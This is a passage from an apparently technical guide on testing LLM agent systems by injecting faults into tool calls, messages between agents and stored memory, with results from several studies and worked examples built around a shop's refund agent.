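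## Injected tool faults: late, intermittent and degraded responses

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault at a chosen point in a test system to observe the effects. In an agent system, the boundary between the agent and its tools is a convenient point. A small program there can delay, withhold or alter a tool's reply without changing the model or the tool. Researchers also inject faults into messages between agents. Fault injection is one way to check the effects that an analyst has predicted on an FMEA worksheet.

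### From a guide word to a test

To turn a guide word into a test, the analyst chooses a tool, a fault, a schedule and a measure of success. The schedule determines which calls the fault affects. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) defines an injection similarly, by its place in the system, the condition that activates it and the change it makes. Here are four invented tests for the refund agent.

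| Guide word | Tool | Fault | Schedule | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Payment tool | Receipt arrives after 15 seconds, against a limit of 10 | First call only | Transfers in the bank's record |
| Intermittent | Retriever | Search returns an error | 30% of calls, at random | Requests decided as staff would decide them |
| Degraded | Retriever | Policy arrives without its exceptions | Every call | Damaged goods wrongly refused |
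| Value | Retriever | Old bank account replaces the current one | First call only | Transfers to the old account |

The schedule of a fault can matter as much as the fault itself. If each search call has an independent 30% chance of failing and the agent tries up to three times, the agent ends up without the policy in only 2.7% of requests (0.3³). If the search has failed permanently, the agent never gets the policy, and retrying only wastes time.

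Some guide words are hard to test at this boundary. "Premature" and "stuck" usually describe the orchestrator or a model call, so a faulty reply can at most provoke those failures. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the injector creates a loop by forcing the agent to repeat a call. This tests whether a monitor notices a loop, but not whether the agent would enter one unforced. The injector also redirects calls to a different tool, which matches the shop's own prompt "wrong target".

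Testers need fault-free runs for comparison because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six language models on 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model left the test environment in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So if 60% of the runs with a fault end in the same state as a fault-free run, the fault has probably done little harm. Testers also need to confirm that the fault occurred. Kraishan excluded 29% of the trials planned to remove a tool because the agent never called that tool at the relevant stage.

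An accurate count of failures can still mislead. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information in each. Suppose the refund agent pays into an old bank account. If it had also read a record with the new account, it ignored evidence. If none of its calls could have revealed the new account, it had no way to notice the error, and a better model would not help.

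### Faults drawn from incident reports

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which an agent requests an action from a tool server and receives a result or an error. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 2026) built a fault injector for this connection. To get a realistic mixture of faults, they collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads, which GPT-4o sorted by the kind and duration of failure. Most threads described no failure, but 13,824 described one whose kind and duration were clear. The guide words in the last column are not part of the study.

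| Fault | What the injector does | Share of reports | Hardware guide word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% | Lost |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% | Other |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% | Late, or never |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number for a text | 4.0% | Other |
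| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% | Late, or never |
| Minor mistake | Slightly alters about 8% of the words | 1.4% | Degraded |

Each fault followed one of three schedules. A *permanent* fault affects every call once it starts, a *transient* fault affects a single call, and an *intermittent* fault comes and goes over several calls. Of the reported failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. The permanent share is probably lower in everyday use, because people seldom report an error that disappears before they can reproduce it. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mixture a stress profile.

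They then ran 25 tasks on two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination of task, model and framework three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with an injector that changed nothing, and with the fault mixture. This made 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 0 to 10.

With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework. On tasks they finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. Most of the drop therefore came from poor answers in finished runs, and an operator who only counts finished runs would miss it.

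Iannillo and colleagues report this drop only for all the faults combined, not for each kind. Permanent explicit errors made up 59.5% of the 1,905 faults that occurred, so the result mainly describes agents whose tools have stopped working. It provides almost no evidence about intermittent faults, because only 9 of the faults were transient or intermittent.

The shortage came partly from how the injector applied its schedule. Based on the incident reports, an intermittent delay should have affected about a quarter of calls, since 51 of 208 reports described intermittent rather than permanent faults. In the finished injector, such a fault stayed active for about 4.3 calls on average and affected each of them with a probability of 9.75%, so the expected number was 0.42 faults per episode. For explicit errors, it was about 0.1. Half of the runs made two tool calls or fewer, so most episodes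 ended before a fault could occur.

Some answers also score higher than they should. In one run, an agent converted units from memory without calling any tool, and it received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. Answering from memory is harmless when converting inches to centimetres, but not when reporting an account balance. Such runs occurred 27 times with the fault mixture and 21 times with the injector that changed nothing, so faults were not the main reason for them.

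### Model size

The larger model did not tolerate faults noticeably better. Iannillo and colleagues compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept, as a share, when faults were injected. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37, which is wide enough to include a large advantage for either model.

The two models also scored about the same without faults (8.13 and 8.37 on the runs they finished), so these tasks hardly distinguished them. With faults, the larger model finished fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), but about half of that gap existed without faults. Both models belong to one family and are well behind the strongest current models. The study is a good reason not to assume that a bigger model needs less protection from tool faults, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

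The framework may matter more than the model. Agents built with LangChain kept more of their score than agents built with the other two frameworks. This evidence is weak too, because agents in one of the other frameworks called tools more often and met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

### Rate limits and schema changes

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested one kind of fault at a time on agents that scheduled meetings, booked travel, handled support tickets and placed orders. One fault was a *rate limit*, a cap on requests in a given period. A service at its limit refuses further requests until some time has passed.

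| Fault | Failed runs (of 80) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 1 | 98.75% |
| Partial response | 2 | 97.5% |
| Mixture of faults | 3 | 96.25% |
| Rate limit | 5 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits did the most damage, but they caused only four more failures than timeouts did. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

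The ranking is still plausible, because agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying. An agent that does retry has to wait first. If the service refuses requests for a minute, an immediate retry is premature. "Premature" is on the hardware list, but an analyst will find this mistake only by applying the word to the agent's retry, not to the service.

A *schema change* changes the names or formats of a tool's fields, so the agent's calls no longer match. Gupta included schema changes in the mixture, at 15% of the faults, but did not test them separately. Gupta reports only that the resulting errors spread through later tool calls.

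Other experiments suggest that agents cope well when the mismatch is visible. In Kraishan's trials, the tool rejected the outdated call with an error, and recovery stayed within the normal variation between runs. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on ten scenarios for each of 12 faults, and every agent handled all ten schema-change scenarios. A tool that silently ignores an outdated field would probably be more dangerous. If the payment tool renamed "amount", ignored the old name and refunded the full price by default, nobody would see an error.

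### Actions that may or may not have happened

A retry is riskier when the tool changes something. An action is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but sending £30 is not. The idempotency key in the refund example is meant to make a repeated payment harmless.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what happens when something interrupts an agent's action. The trials replayed 96 responses that two language models had already produced for 24 invented cases, so no model ran during any trial. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case from one stage to the next. A separate record at the target system showed what had actually happened.

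Xu compared several versions of the program that carried out the actions. Three simpler versions kept no lasting record of actions under way and could not detect repeated actions. The full version recorded each action and attached a key to it before sending it. After an interruption, it queried the target to check whether the action had taken effect, a step called *reconciliation*.

| Fault | Repeated actions, each simpler version | Repeated actions, full version |
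|---|---|---|
| Crash just after the action, or the same request delivered twice | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Reply lost or delayed | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

All 66 repeats after a lost or delayed reply involved alerts and tickets. The other 34 trials moved a case to its next stage, and none repeated the action, because the target checked the current stage and rejected the second request. The shop could protect itself in the same way by making the payment tool reject a second refund for the same item.

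When Xu switched off reconciliation but kept the keys, the program repeated no actions. But in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Its record listed the action as unfinished, and the program did not send the request again and had no way to close the entry. At a shop, staff would have to look up each case.

This does not contradict Li's proof about idempotency keys, because the outcome stayed unknown partly because Xu's program was designed to stop instead of repeating the request. The shop could repeat the request under the same key or reconcile, but only reconciliation still works after the key has expired.

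Without the lasting record, the program recovered from only 200 of 300 interruptions, while the full version recovered from all 300. In all 170 relevant trials without it, the action had taken effect but the program had no record of completing it. In 200 trials with a crash before the action, Xu found no case where the program recorded the action as complete although it had never happened, with or without the lasting record.

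The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also could not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made the saving fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu wrote both the program and the target, and the trials reused the same few cases. The counts show that these protections work as designed in a controlled setting, but they don't measure how often real agents duplicate an action.

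### When retries work

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares retries with an orchestrator that first identifies the kind of failure and then picks a remedy, such as repeating a call after a pause, repairing the call's arguments or fetching newer documents. The main tests used 100 invented tasks and simulated tools, with fixed programs in place of a model. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded for each number of permitted recovery attempts.

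| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Planning again from the start | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Remedy matched to the failure | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Matching the remedy to the failure helped most when the orchestrator had only one attempt. With five attempts, plain retries worked almost as well. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the list of remedies, which may have favoured their own orchestrator.

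Retries look much more effective here than in the MCP study, probably in large part because the fault schedules differed. Babu and Agrawal drew the faults afresh for each attempt, so a repeated call often reached a working tool. In the MCP study, 99.5% of the faults that occurred were permanent, so a repeated call hit the same fault.

The agents did not seem to recognise this difference. Iannillo and colleagues read samples of the larger model's written reasoning and found none in which it worked out that a fault was permanent. It usually guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then tried again with a small change or switched to a similar tool. In 38 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series was 12 calls. A tool that is "lost" can leave an agent "stuck", which is a reason to limit retries in the orchestrator.

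Retries also help only with certain faults. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which used a Llama model, it handled 10 of 10 timeouts correctly, up from 3. It still handled only 3 or 4 of 10 cases of out-of-date data correctly, whatever protection they added, because repeating a call does not reveal that a value is old.

### Plausible wrong replies

In a separate test, Babu and Agrawal replaced correct tool output with output that had the right form but the wrong content. The orchestrators without a checker returned a wrong answer in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs and detected none of these errors. A quarter of the runs had no injected fault, so the error rate in the runs with faults was higher. No orchestrator returned an undetected wrong answer when the fault was a timeout or malformed output.

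However, noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery. The orchestrator that matched its remedy to the failure completed 98.2% of runs with at least one malformed output, but only 79.3% of runs with at least one timeout. With plain retries, the completion rates were 68.8% and 62.9%, respectively.

Adding a checker reduced the unnoticed wrong answers to zero, and every task then succeeded. But this checker used the tasks' own success criteria, which the refund agent's checking call would not have. In a small trial with a live model, 29 of 30 runs succeeded without the checker and all 30 succeeded with it.

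Kraishan's trials give a better idea of what live models notice without a checker. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own. Over that baseline, an explicit error raised the reporting rate by 64.5 percentage points and a wrong value by 32.

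Telling the models to check each result made no difference to how many faults they noticed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their plans more often but recovered about equally well. The six models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models may notice more faults.

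Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery in these trials, from the 63.3% baseline to 39.9%. Wrong values could still have caused errors that went uncounted, because Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the test environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run. If an agent told a customer the wrong balance but changed nothing in the environment, the run would still count as recovered. Each fault also happened only once, and later calls worked normally.

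Mazumder and Lia instead scored what the agents did with the faulty reply. The table combines the results for the five agents. An agent handled a timeout correctly if it reported the problem and did not invent an answer, even if it did not complete the task.

| Fault | Handled correctly (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Schema change | 50 |
| Error from the tool | 47 |
| Permission denied | 44 |
| Timeout | 43 |
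| Contradictory data | 26 |
| Out-of-date data | 25 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 |
| Empty result without an error | 21 |

In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census along with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Empty results caused the most trouble. An agent that searches for earlier refunds and receives an empty list may conclude that there were none, even though the search failed. The researchers wrote the wrong-data scenarios themselves, only ten for each fault, and describe their findings as a hypothesis. But the gap between visible and silent faults is large and agrees with Kraishan's results.

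### Which guide words led to the damage

"Late, or never" was the most useful hardware guide word, because it prompts the analyst to consider the lost and delayed replies that made Xu's simpler programs repeat actions. The damage from a late reply depends on the tool, so the analyst should apply the word first to tools that change something. "Lost" covers the explicit errors that dominated the MCP mixture.

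The results for "degraded" are mixed. Partial responses did little harm in Gupta's tests, but in Babu and Agrawal's simulations, plain retries completed only 59.0% of the runs that contained a partial response. There is too little evidence from live models to judge "intermittent".

None of the named hardware conditions leads an analyst to the plausible wrong reply, the fault that live agents were worst at noticing. SHARD's guide word "value" does, although it doesn't indicate that the reply might be old, empty or about something else. Neither list has a specific word for rate limits or schema changes, but an analyst could find them with HAZOP by applying "more" to the frequency of requests and "other than" to the names of fields.

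Both lists also lack a word for an unknown outcome, in which the caller cannot tell whether an action took effect. An analyst who looks only at the tool's output would write "no receipt" and might stop there. Apart from "intermittent", neither list has a word for how long a fault lasts, even though that largely determines whether a retry can work. Analysts can cover both gaps by asking, for every tool failure on the worksheet, whether the action could have happened anyway and whether the same call would fail again.

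## Injected message faults between agents

A message between two agents can go wrong even when both do their jobs properly, so an analyst who examines only the agents will miss the fault. Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into one agent that examines requests and another that pays. The first agent sends approval for a £20 refund, then notices a second damaged item and sends a correction to £30. If the messages arrive in the wrong order, the paying agent will send £20, because it follows the last message it received.

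The link between agents therefore needs its own lines on the worksheet, as the interfaces in the original refund agent did. A message can be lost, repeated, late, out of order, cut short, altered, sent to the wrong agent, or understood differently from how the sender meant it.

### Causes, failure modes and effects on a link

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied communication faults in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems. They first built a taxonomy of 29 categories from 31 communication standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies. Twenty of the categories are causes in the network beneath the agents, such as interference, lost packets and broken connections. Seven describe what the receiving agent would observe, so they are the link's failure modes. The other two are effects on the whole system: disrupted execution, such as a failed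 delegation, and degraded information, such as a plan that has lost a constraint. The taxonomy omits misreading because Zhou and colleagues excluded errors that come purely from a model's own reasoning.

In 3,600 runs with network faults, causes and failure modes did not match one to one. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Lost packets and reset connections also led to timeouts. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept an altered message, probably because ordinary network software discards them. Duplicated packets did not produce repeated messages, but retries consistently did. Altered and repeated messages are therefore more likely to come from the software that runs the agents than from the network.

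Here are the seven failure modes with examples from the divided refund agent. The guide words are not part of the taxonomy.

| Message fault | Example | Seven conditions | SHARD word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, or past its deadline | The decision arrives after the case has closed | Late, or never | Late |
| Not delivered | The decision never arrives | Late, or never | Omission |
| Unreadable or incomplete | The decision arrives without the account number | Degraded | Value |
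| Altered, or attached to the wrong case | One customer's decision arrives under another's order number | Other | Value |
| Repeated | The same decision arrives twice | Other | Commission |
| Out of order, or out of date | The correction to £30 arrives before the original £20 | Other | No clear match |
| Wrong structure | The amount arrives in a field meant for the date | Other | Value |

The military list lacks a word for repetition, but SHARD's "commission" covers it. Both lists have trouble with order. SHARD's words apply to one delivery at a time, so they can miss that the two refund messages arrived in the wrong order if each arrived within the time limit with the content the sender intended. A message to the wrong recipient appears in SHARD as an omission for one agent and a commission for another, and nothing shows the analyst that the two entries describe one event.

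Car makers already have names for these faults in messages between a vehicle's control units. In AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), a standard from an industry partnership, "repetition" means that the same message arrived more than once. "Incorrect addressing" means that a receiver accepted information from the wrong sender, or that the wrong receiver accepted it. The standard also lists "incorrect sequence", and two terms that are useful when one agent writes to several others: "subset", where only some receivers get the information, and "asymmetric information", where they get different versions. For example, if the shop changes its policy and only the decision call receives the new text, the checking call may flag correct decisions.

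### Matched runs with and without a fault

Zhou and colleagues built three workflows in AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

- In the *sequential* workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The *flat* workflow adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent.
- In the *hierarchical* workflow, a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, receives the evidence and decides.

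The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among the strongest current models.

A small program intercepted each message after the sender had finished it and before the receiver read it. The program could introduce a fault at three stages: the request for work, the observation that comes back from a tool or website, and the handover of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. Every run with a fault had a matching clean run with the same task, workflow and model. Clean messages passed through the same program unchanged, so its presence cannot explain a difference between the two runs. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times and checked whether the fault had reached its target. It had in 15,882 of the 16,200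 planned runs.

They measured the damage as follows:

loss = (runs that fail with the fault but succeed without it) / (runs that succeed without it)

If 80 of 100 tasks succeed in clean runs and 60 of those 80 fail once the fault is present, the loss is 75%. The other 20 tasks failed without the fault, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

For some tasks, a run counted as successful only if the delivered evidence supported the answer. A correct answer with missing evidence counted as a failure, which probably raised the failure rates for incomplete messages.

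### Damage by type of fault

Of the runs with an injected fault, 80.2% failed, including some that would have failed anyway. The rate varied little by fault type, from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for incomplete messages. The fault types differed much more in how often the failure was silent.

| Fault | Stage | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but readable message | Evidence | 76.2% |
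| Altered content | Evidence | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | Evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost message | Request | 2.3% |
| Lost message | Evidence | 0% |
| Missed deadline | Evidence | 0% |

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. These records seem to cover about two thirds of all failures. The percentage also depends on the mix of faults. Incomplete messages account for 69.6% of the silent failures, so a system that rarely truncates messages would have a smaller share of silent failures.

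The most harmful fault depended on the task. In the flat workflow, altered content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Incomplete messages caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses evidence. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so they failed when a piece was missing. In shopping, the agent could complete its purchase and still fail if a later fault changed the evidence for that purchase.

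### Damage by stage

The stage mattered because it determined whether the system had another chance to get the information. Website administration is the clearest example. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models when a message was lost, counting only tasks that succeeded without the fault.

| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
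| Sequential | 56.2–90.7% | 35.4–75.9% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 55.1–94.6% | 34.7–75.0% | 0% |
| Flat | 55.1–87.0% | 34.7–78.6% | 94.4–100% |

In these tasks, an agent looks at one page after another, so it often sees the lost information again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs with a lost observation in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. A later table of data arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The agent had stopped browsing by the evidence stage, and none of the 110 matching runs with lost evidence included another tool call. On the forum, software and office tasks, no run recovered from a lost request or observation, and the traces showed no attempt to collect the evidence again.

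An analyst should give the same fault a separate line at each stage, because its end effect can differ completely between stages. For the divided refund agent, a lost policy document is a minor fault if the agent will search again and a serious one if it has finished searching.

### A second route for the evidence

Across all the faults, the flat workflow kept 53.0% task success, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In a matched set of failures, moving to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0%, while changing the model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design. The flat workflow's direct link carried a copy of the evidence that the injected fault could not affect, whereas real faults may affect both links.

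The extra link also did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential runs. Because the flat workflow prevented many visible failures, silent ones made up 51.6% of its remaining failures.

A workflow's name is a poor guide to its robustness. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that a hierarchical structure was the most robust, with performance falling by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two others. That experiment put mistakes into the agents' own responses. Its hierarchy had two lower agents that exchanged messages with each other, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had a single worker and a single source of evidence. A developer should therefore count the independent routes to a piece of information.

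### What protection recovered

In a separate study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. One resent lost messages and discarded repeated ones. The other checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it was not. Without protection there were 106 failures. Resending and discarding messages recovered 67.9% of them, and checking the evidence recovered only the other 32.1%.

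| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or repeated message | 0% | 100% |
| Incomplete message | 55.6% | 100% |
| Evidence with the wrong identity | 50.0% | 100% |

Recovery required a source that the fault had not affected. Protection rescued all 18 sequential runs when corruption affected only the first handover, but none when it also affected the replacement evidence. Resending the same corrupted copy did not help. Protection also could not improve on the model's ordinary performance. On a set of forum tasks, it raised success to 77.8%, the same rate as in clean runs.

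In one test of the flat workflow without protection, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence. An analyst who looks only at the end effect would miss this error, which would matter as soon as the second route failed.

Fetching evidence again only after a failed check took two fewer network requests per clean run than fetching it every time, a reduction of 13.3% to 15.4%.

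### MAS-FIRE

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader taxonomy of 15 faults, most of them in the agents or their instructions. Only three concern message traffic: a flood of messages, a cycle in which agents exchange messages without progress, and a broadcast to agents that have no use for it. The first two fall under the guide word "repetition" and the third under "incorrect addressing". Jia and colleagues treat lost information as a fault inside an agent, while Zhou and colleagues would record it as a fault on the link if the information disappeared in transit. Either placement works, but a worksheet should use one consistently.

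They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 and measured how many normally successful tasks still succeeded when they injected a fault. With the three message faults, more than 93% did. They tested these faults only in MetaGPT, because the other two systems had no separate communication module in which to inject them. MetaGPT filters out repeated messages and delivers each message only to the roles that subscribe to it. These filters probably explain the high success rate, since repeated messages caused every run to fail in Zhou and colleagues' unprotected system. "Repetition" belongs on the worksheet even if the analysis finds that the system already handles repeated messages.

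The fault that Jia and colleagues call *blind trust* did far more damage. They instructed an agent to accept another agent's output without checking it, then put errors into that output. No tasks succeeded in MetaGPT or in Camel, a system of two cooperating agents. In Table-Critic, where a judging agent normally sends wrong answers back for correction, 70.6% of tasks succeeded with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, because the stronger model obeyed the bad instruction more faithfully. Blind trust combines two failures, a wrong message and a disabled check, so an analyst would skip it under the single-failure rule unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. A developer could disable the check by accident, for instance by adding "the decision agent has already checked the policy" to the checking call's prompt.

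When messages lost essential information, about 67% of tasks still succeeded in Camel, where two agents pass messages back and forth, and over 90% in MetaGPT, where agents can look up earlier messages in a shared pool. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a second route to the information limits the damage.

### Where to insert and record each fault

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that injects faults into an existing system and records each run as a trace. It can act when an agent sends a message, receives one, calls a tool or calls the model. Each trace entry for a sent or received message records the sender, the intended receiver, a message number and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text changes. The entry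 also labels any injected fault, so a developer can compare the faulty run with a clean one step by step.

The table shows how this would work for each message fault. The last column is an inference from the fields that the tool records.

| Message fault | Where to insert it | Available in llmmas-otel | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Sending or receiving | Yes | A message sent but not received |
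| Late | Sending or receiving | Yes | A long gap between the two entries |
| Cut short | Sending | Yes | A different hash from the full text |
| Altered | Between the two | No | Different hashes at the two ends |
| Repeated | Between the two | No | One message number received twice |
| Out of order | Between the two | No | Messages received in a different order from sending |
| Wrong recipient | Between the two | No | A receiver other than the intended one |
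| Misread | Inside the receiving agent | No | None; the hashes match |

The tool's message faults also leave out the three faults that the military list has no word for, although the tool's traces could reveal them. Developers can add new faults without changing the system under test.

Seyedghorban and colleagues used the tool to delay one message by one second in ChatDev, the simulated software company also studied for MAST. Runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must account for most of the average. Since agents' running times vary anyway, the delay may not have caused all of the increase.

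### Why readable text hides a fault

Unlike most conventional programs, a model call often continues when part of its input is missing, perhaps filling the gap with a plausible guess. Iannillo and colleagues' agent did something similar when it converted units from memory without calling its tool. This would explain why message faults between agents are so often silent.

The silent failures support half of this explanation. They were common when the receiver got a readable message with something missing, and absent when the evidence never arrived. A model can fill a gap only if the system runs it, and a missing message often stops the workflow before the model runs.

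There is much less evidence for guessing. Zhou and colleagues describe a silent failure on a forum task in which the worker's message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer matched the expected one, so the run failed because of the missing evidence, not an invented fact. Zhou and colleagues didn't count how many silent failures involved a guess. Jia and colleagues observed some agents that recognised a vague instruction and guessed, but others didn't notice the vagueness, or noticed it but had no way to ask.

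The explanation also overstates the difference between a conventional program and a model. A program raises an error over a missing field only if somebody wrote a check for it, and it will accept a wrong amount in the correct format as readily as a model will. A missing check explains the silent failures better than a model's tendency to guess does.

For the refund agent, that favours a plain program that rejects any handover missing an order number, an amount or an account. It would not detect the loss of an optional sentence, such as "the customer has already received £10". AUTOSAR's message formats include a counter, an identifier, a length and a checksum, which the receiver can verify without understanding the content. A length or checksum would reveal that the sentence was lost in transit, but not that the sending model never wrote it.

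## An email assistant whose stored memory was corrupted

A note in an agent's memory is like a message between agents, except that the receiver is a later run of the same agent, perhaps months afterwards. By then the original conversation is over, so the agent may have no sender to ask. The agent can also retrieve the same note for every similar request, which is why *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad write can affect many later steps.

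### The operations of memory

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines four basic memory operations. A *write* adds an entry, a *read* retrieves the entries relevant to a query, an *update* changes an existing entry to reflect new information, and a *delete* removes an obsolete or irrelevant entry. An analyst should add *keep*, because entries can go out of date or change between these operations, for example when a program condenses them into a summary.

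Each operation also needs a rule for when it should happen. *AIM* (2026), a framework for memory that several users share, allows an update only if the new information contradicts or builds on an existing entry for the same user. It requires a search whenever the user asks about something, even if the search finds nothing. With such rules, an analyst can tell whether an operation was wrongly skipped or wrongly performed. The table applies the guide words to the refund agent's notes.

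| Operation | Guide word | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Late, or never | The customer gives a new bank account, and no note records it |
| Write | Premature | "The kettle broke in the post" goes into the notes before anyone confirms it |
| Write | Commission | A sentence from a customer's message goes into the notes as a rule of the shop |
| Keep | Stuck | "Use my sister's account until June" is still in force in September |
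| Keep | Degraded | A summary of ten conversations leaves out a refund already paid |
| Retrieve | Intermittent | The same search finds the bank account on some runs only |
| Retrieve | Value | The search returns the notes of another customer with the same name |
| Update | Late, or never | The new account becomes an extra note, and the old note stays as it was |
| Update | Value | The update changes the date of a note and leaves the old account in it |
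| Delete | Premature | The store is full and removes its oldest note, which holds the bank account |
| Delete | Late, or never | The customer asks the shop to forget an address, but a summary still contains it |
| Delete | Commission | One customer's request removes another customer's note |

Researchers have reported several of these failures. *MemTrace* (2026) found that Mem0, a memory system for agents, tended to drop fine details when writing and sometimes changed an entry's date without changing its content. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes memory systems that delete entries by age, regardless of their importance to the user. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have measured deletion less than any other memory operation.

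### Lost memory and frozen memory

Memory is *lost* when a fact is no longer there, and *frozen* when it still supplies the old version after the fact has changed. If the refund agent has lost the customer's bank account number, it may at least ask for it, whereas with frozen memory it pays the refund into the old account.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in ten memory systems. They generated histories of 50 sessions in which some facts changed and others didn't, then asked questions and scored the answers by fixed rules. These are the results for five of the systems with gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model.

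| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost | Changed facts answered with an old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidating | Rewrites itself to stay within a set length | 97% | 4% |
| Self-managed | The model keeps its own notes | 9% | 6% |
| Naive RAG | Stores the raw conversation and searches it | 0% | 54% |
| MemoryOS | A model turns the conversation into entries and searches them | 0% | 85% |
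| SimpleMem | A model turns the conversation into entries and searches them | 0% | 9% |

A developer who tested only for lost facts would choose MemoryOS over the self-managed notes, and one who tested only for old versions would choose the consolidating memory. SimpleMem did well on both tests, so reducing one failure does not have to increase the other. But its result depends on the model, and with the older GPT-4o mini it gave an old version of 43% of the changed facts.

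A fact can also be in the store and still not reach the model. Naive RAG lost nothing from its store, but its accuracy on the stored facts fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50, because the search returned similar entries instead of the right one. To distinguish this failure from lost memory, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions: with the agent's own memory, with a perfect search of that memory, and with the original evidence. Suppose the accuracies are 50%, 70% and 95%. Then 20 points of the error are attributed to retrieval, 25 to writing, and the last 5 to the model answering wrongly despite having the evidence. Zhu and colleagues use these differences to identify the stage that needs repair, not to divide the causes exactly.

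Frozen memory can have different causes in different systems. *StaleBench* (2026) examined four systems. Between two releases, Mem0 had lost the step that compares a new entry with the old ones, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis after every upgrade. Graphiti marked outdated facts as invalid but ignored the marks when reading. LangMem either kept everything or rewrote it as a chronology, depending on the model, and ERASE also changed facts that the new information didn't mention. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) adds that the part of a memory system that learns from use can be inactive for months without anyone noticing, because searches still return plausible entries.

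### Missed writes and unconfirmed claims

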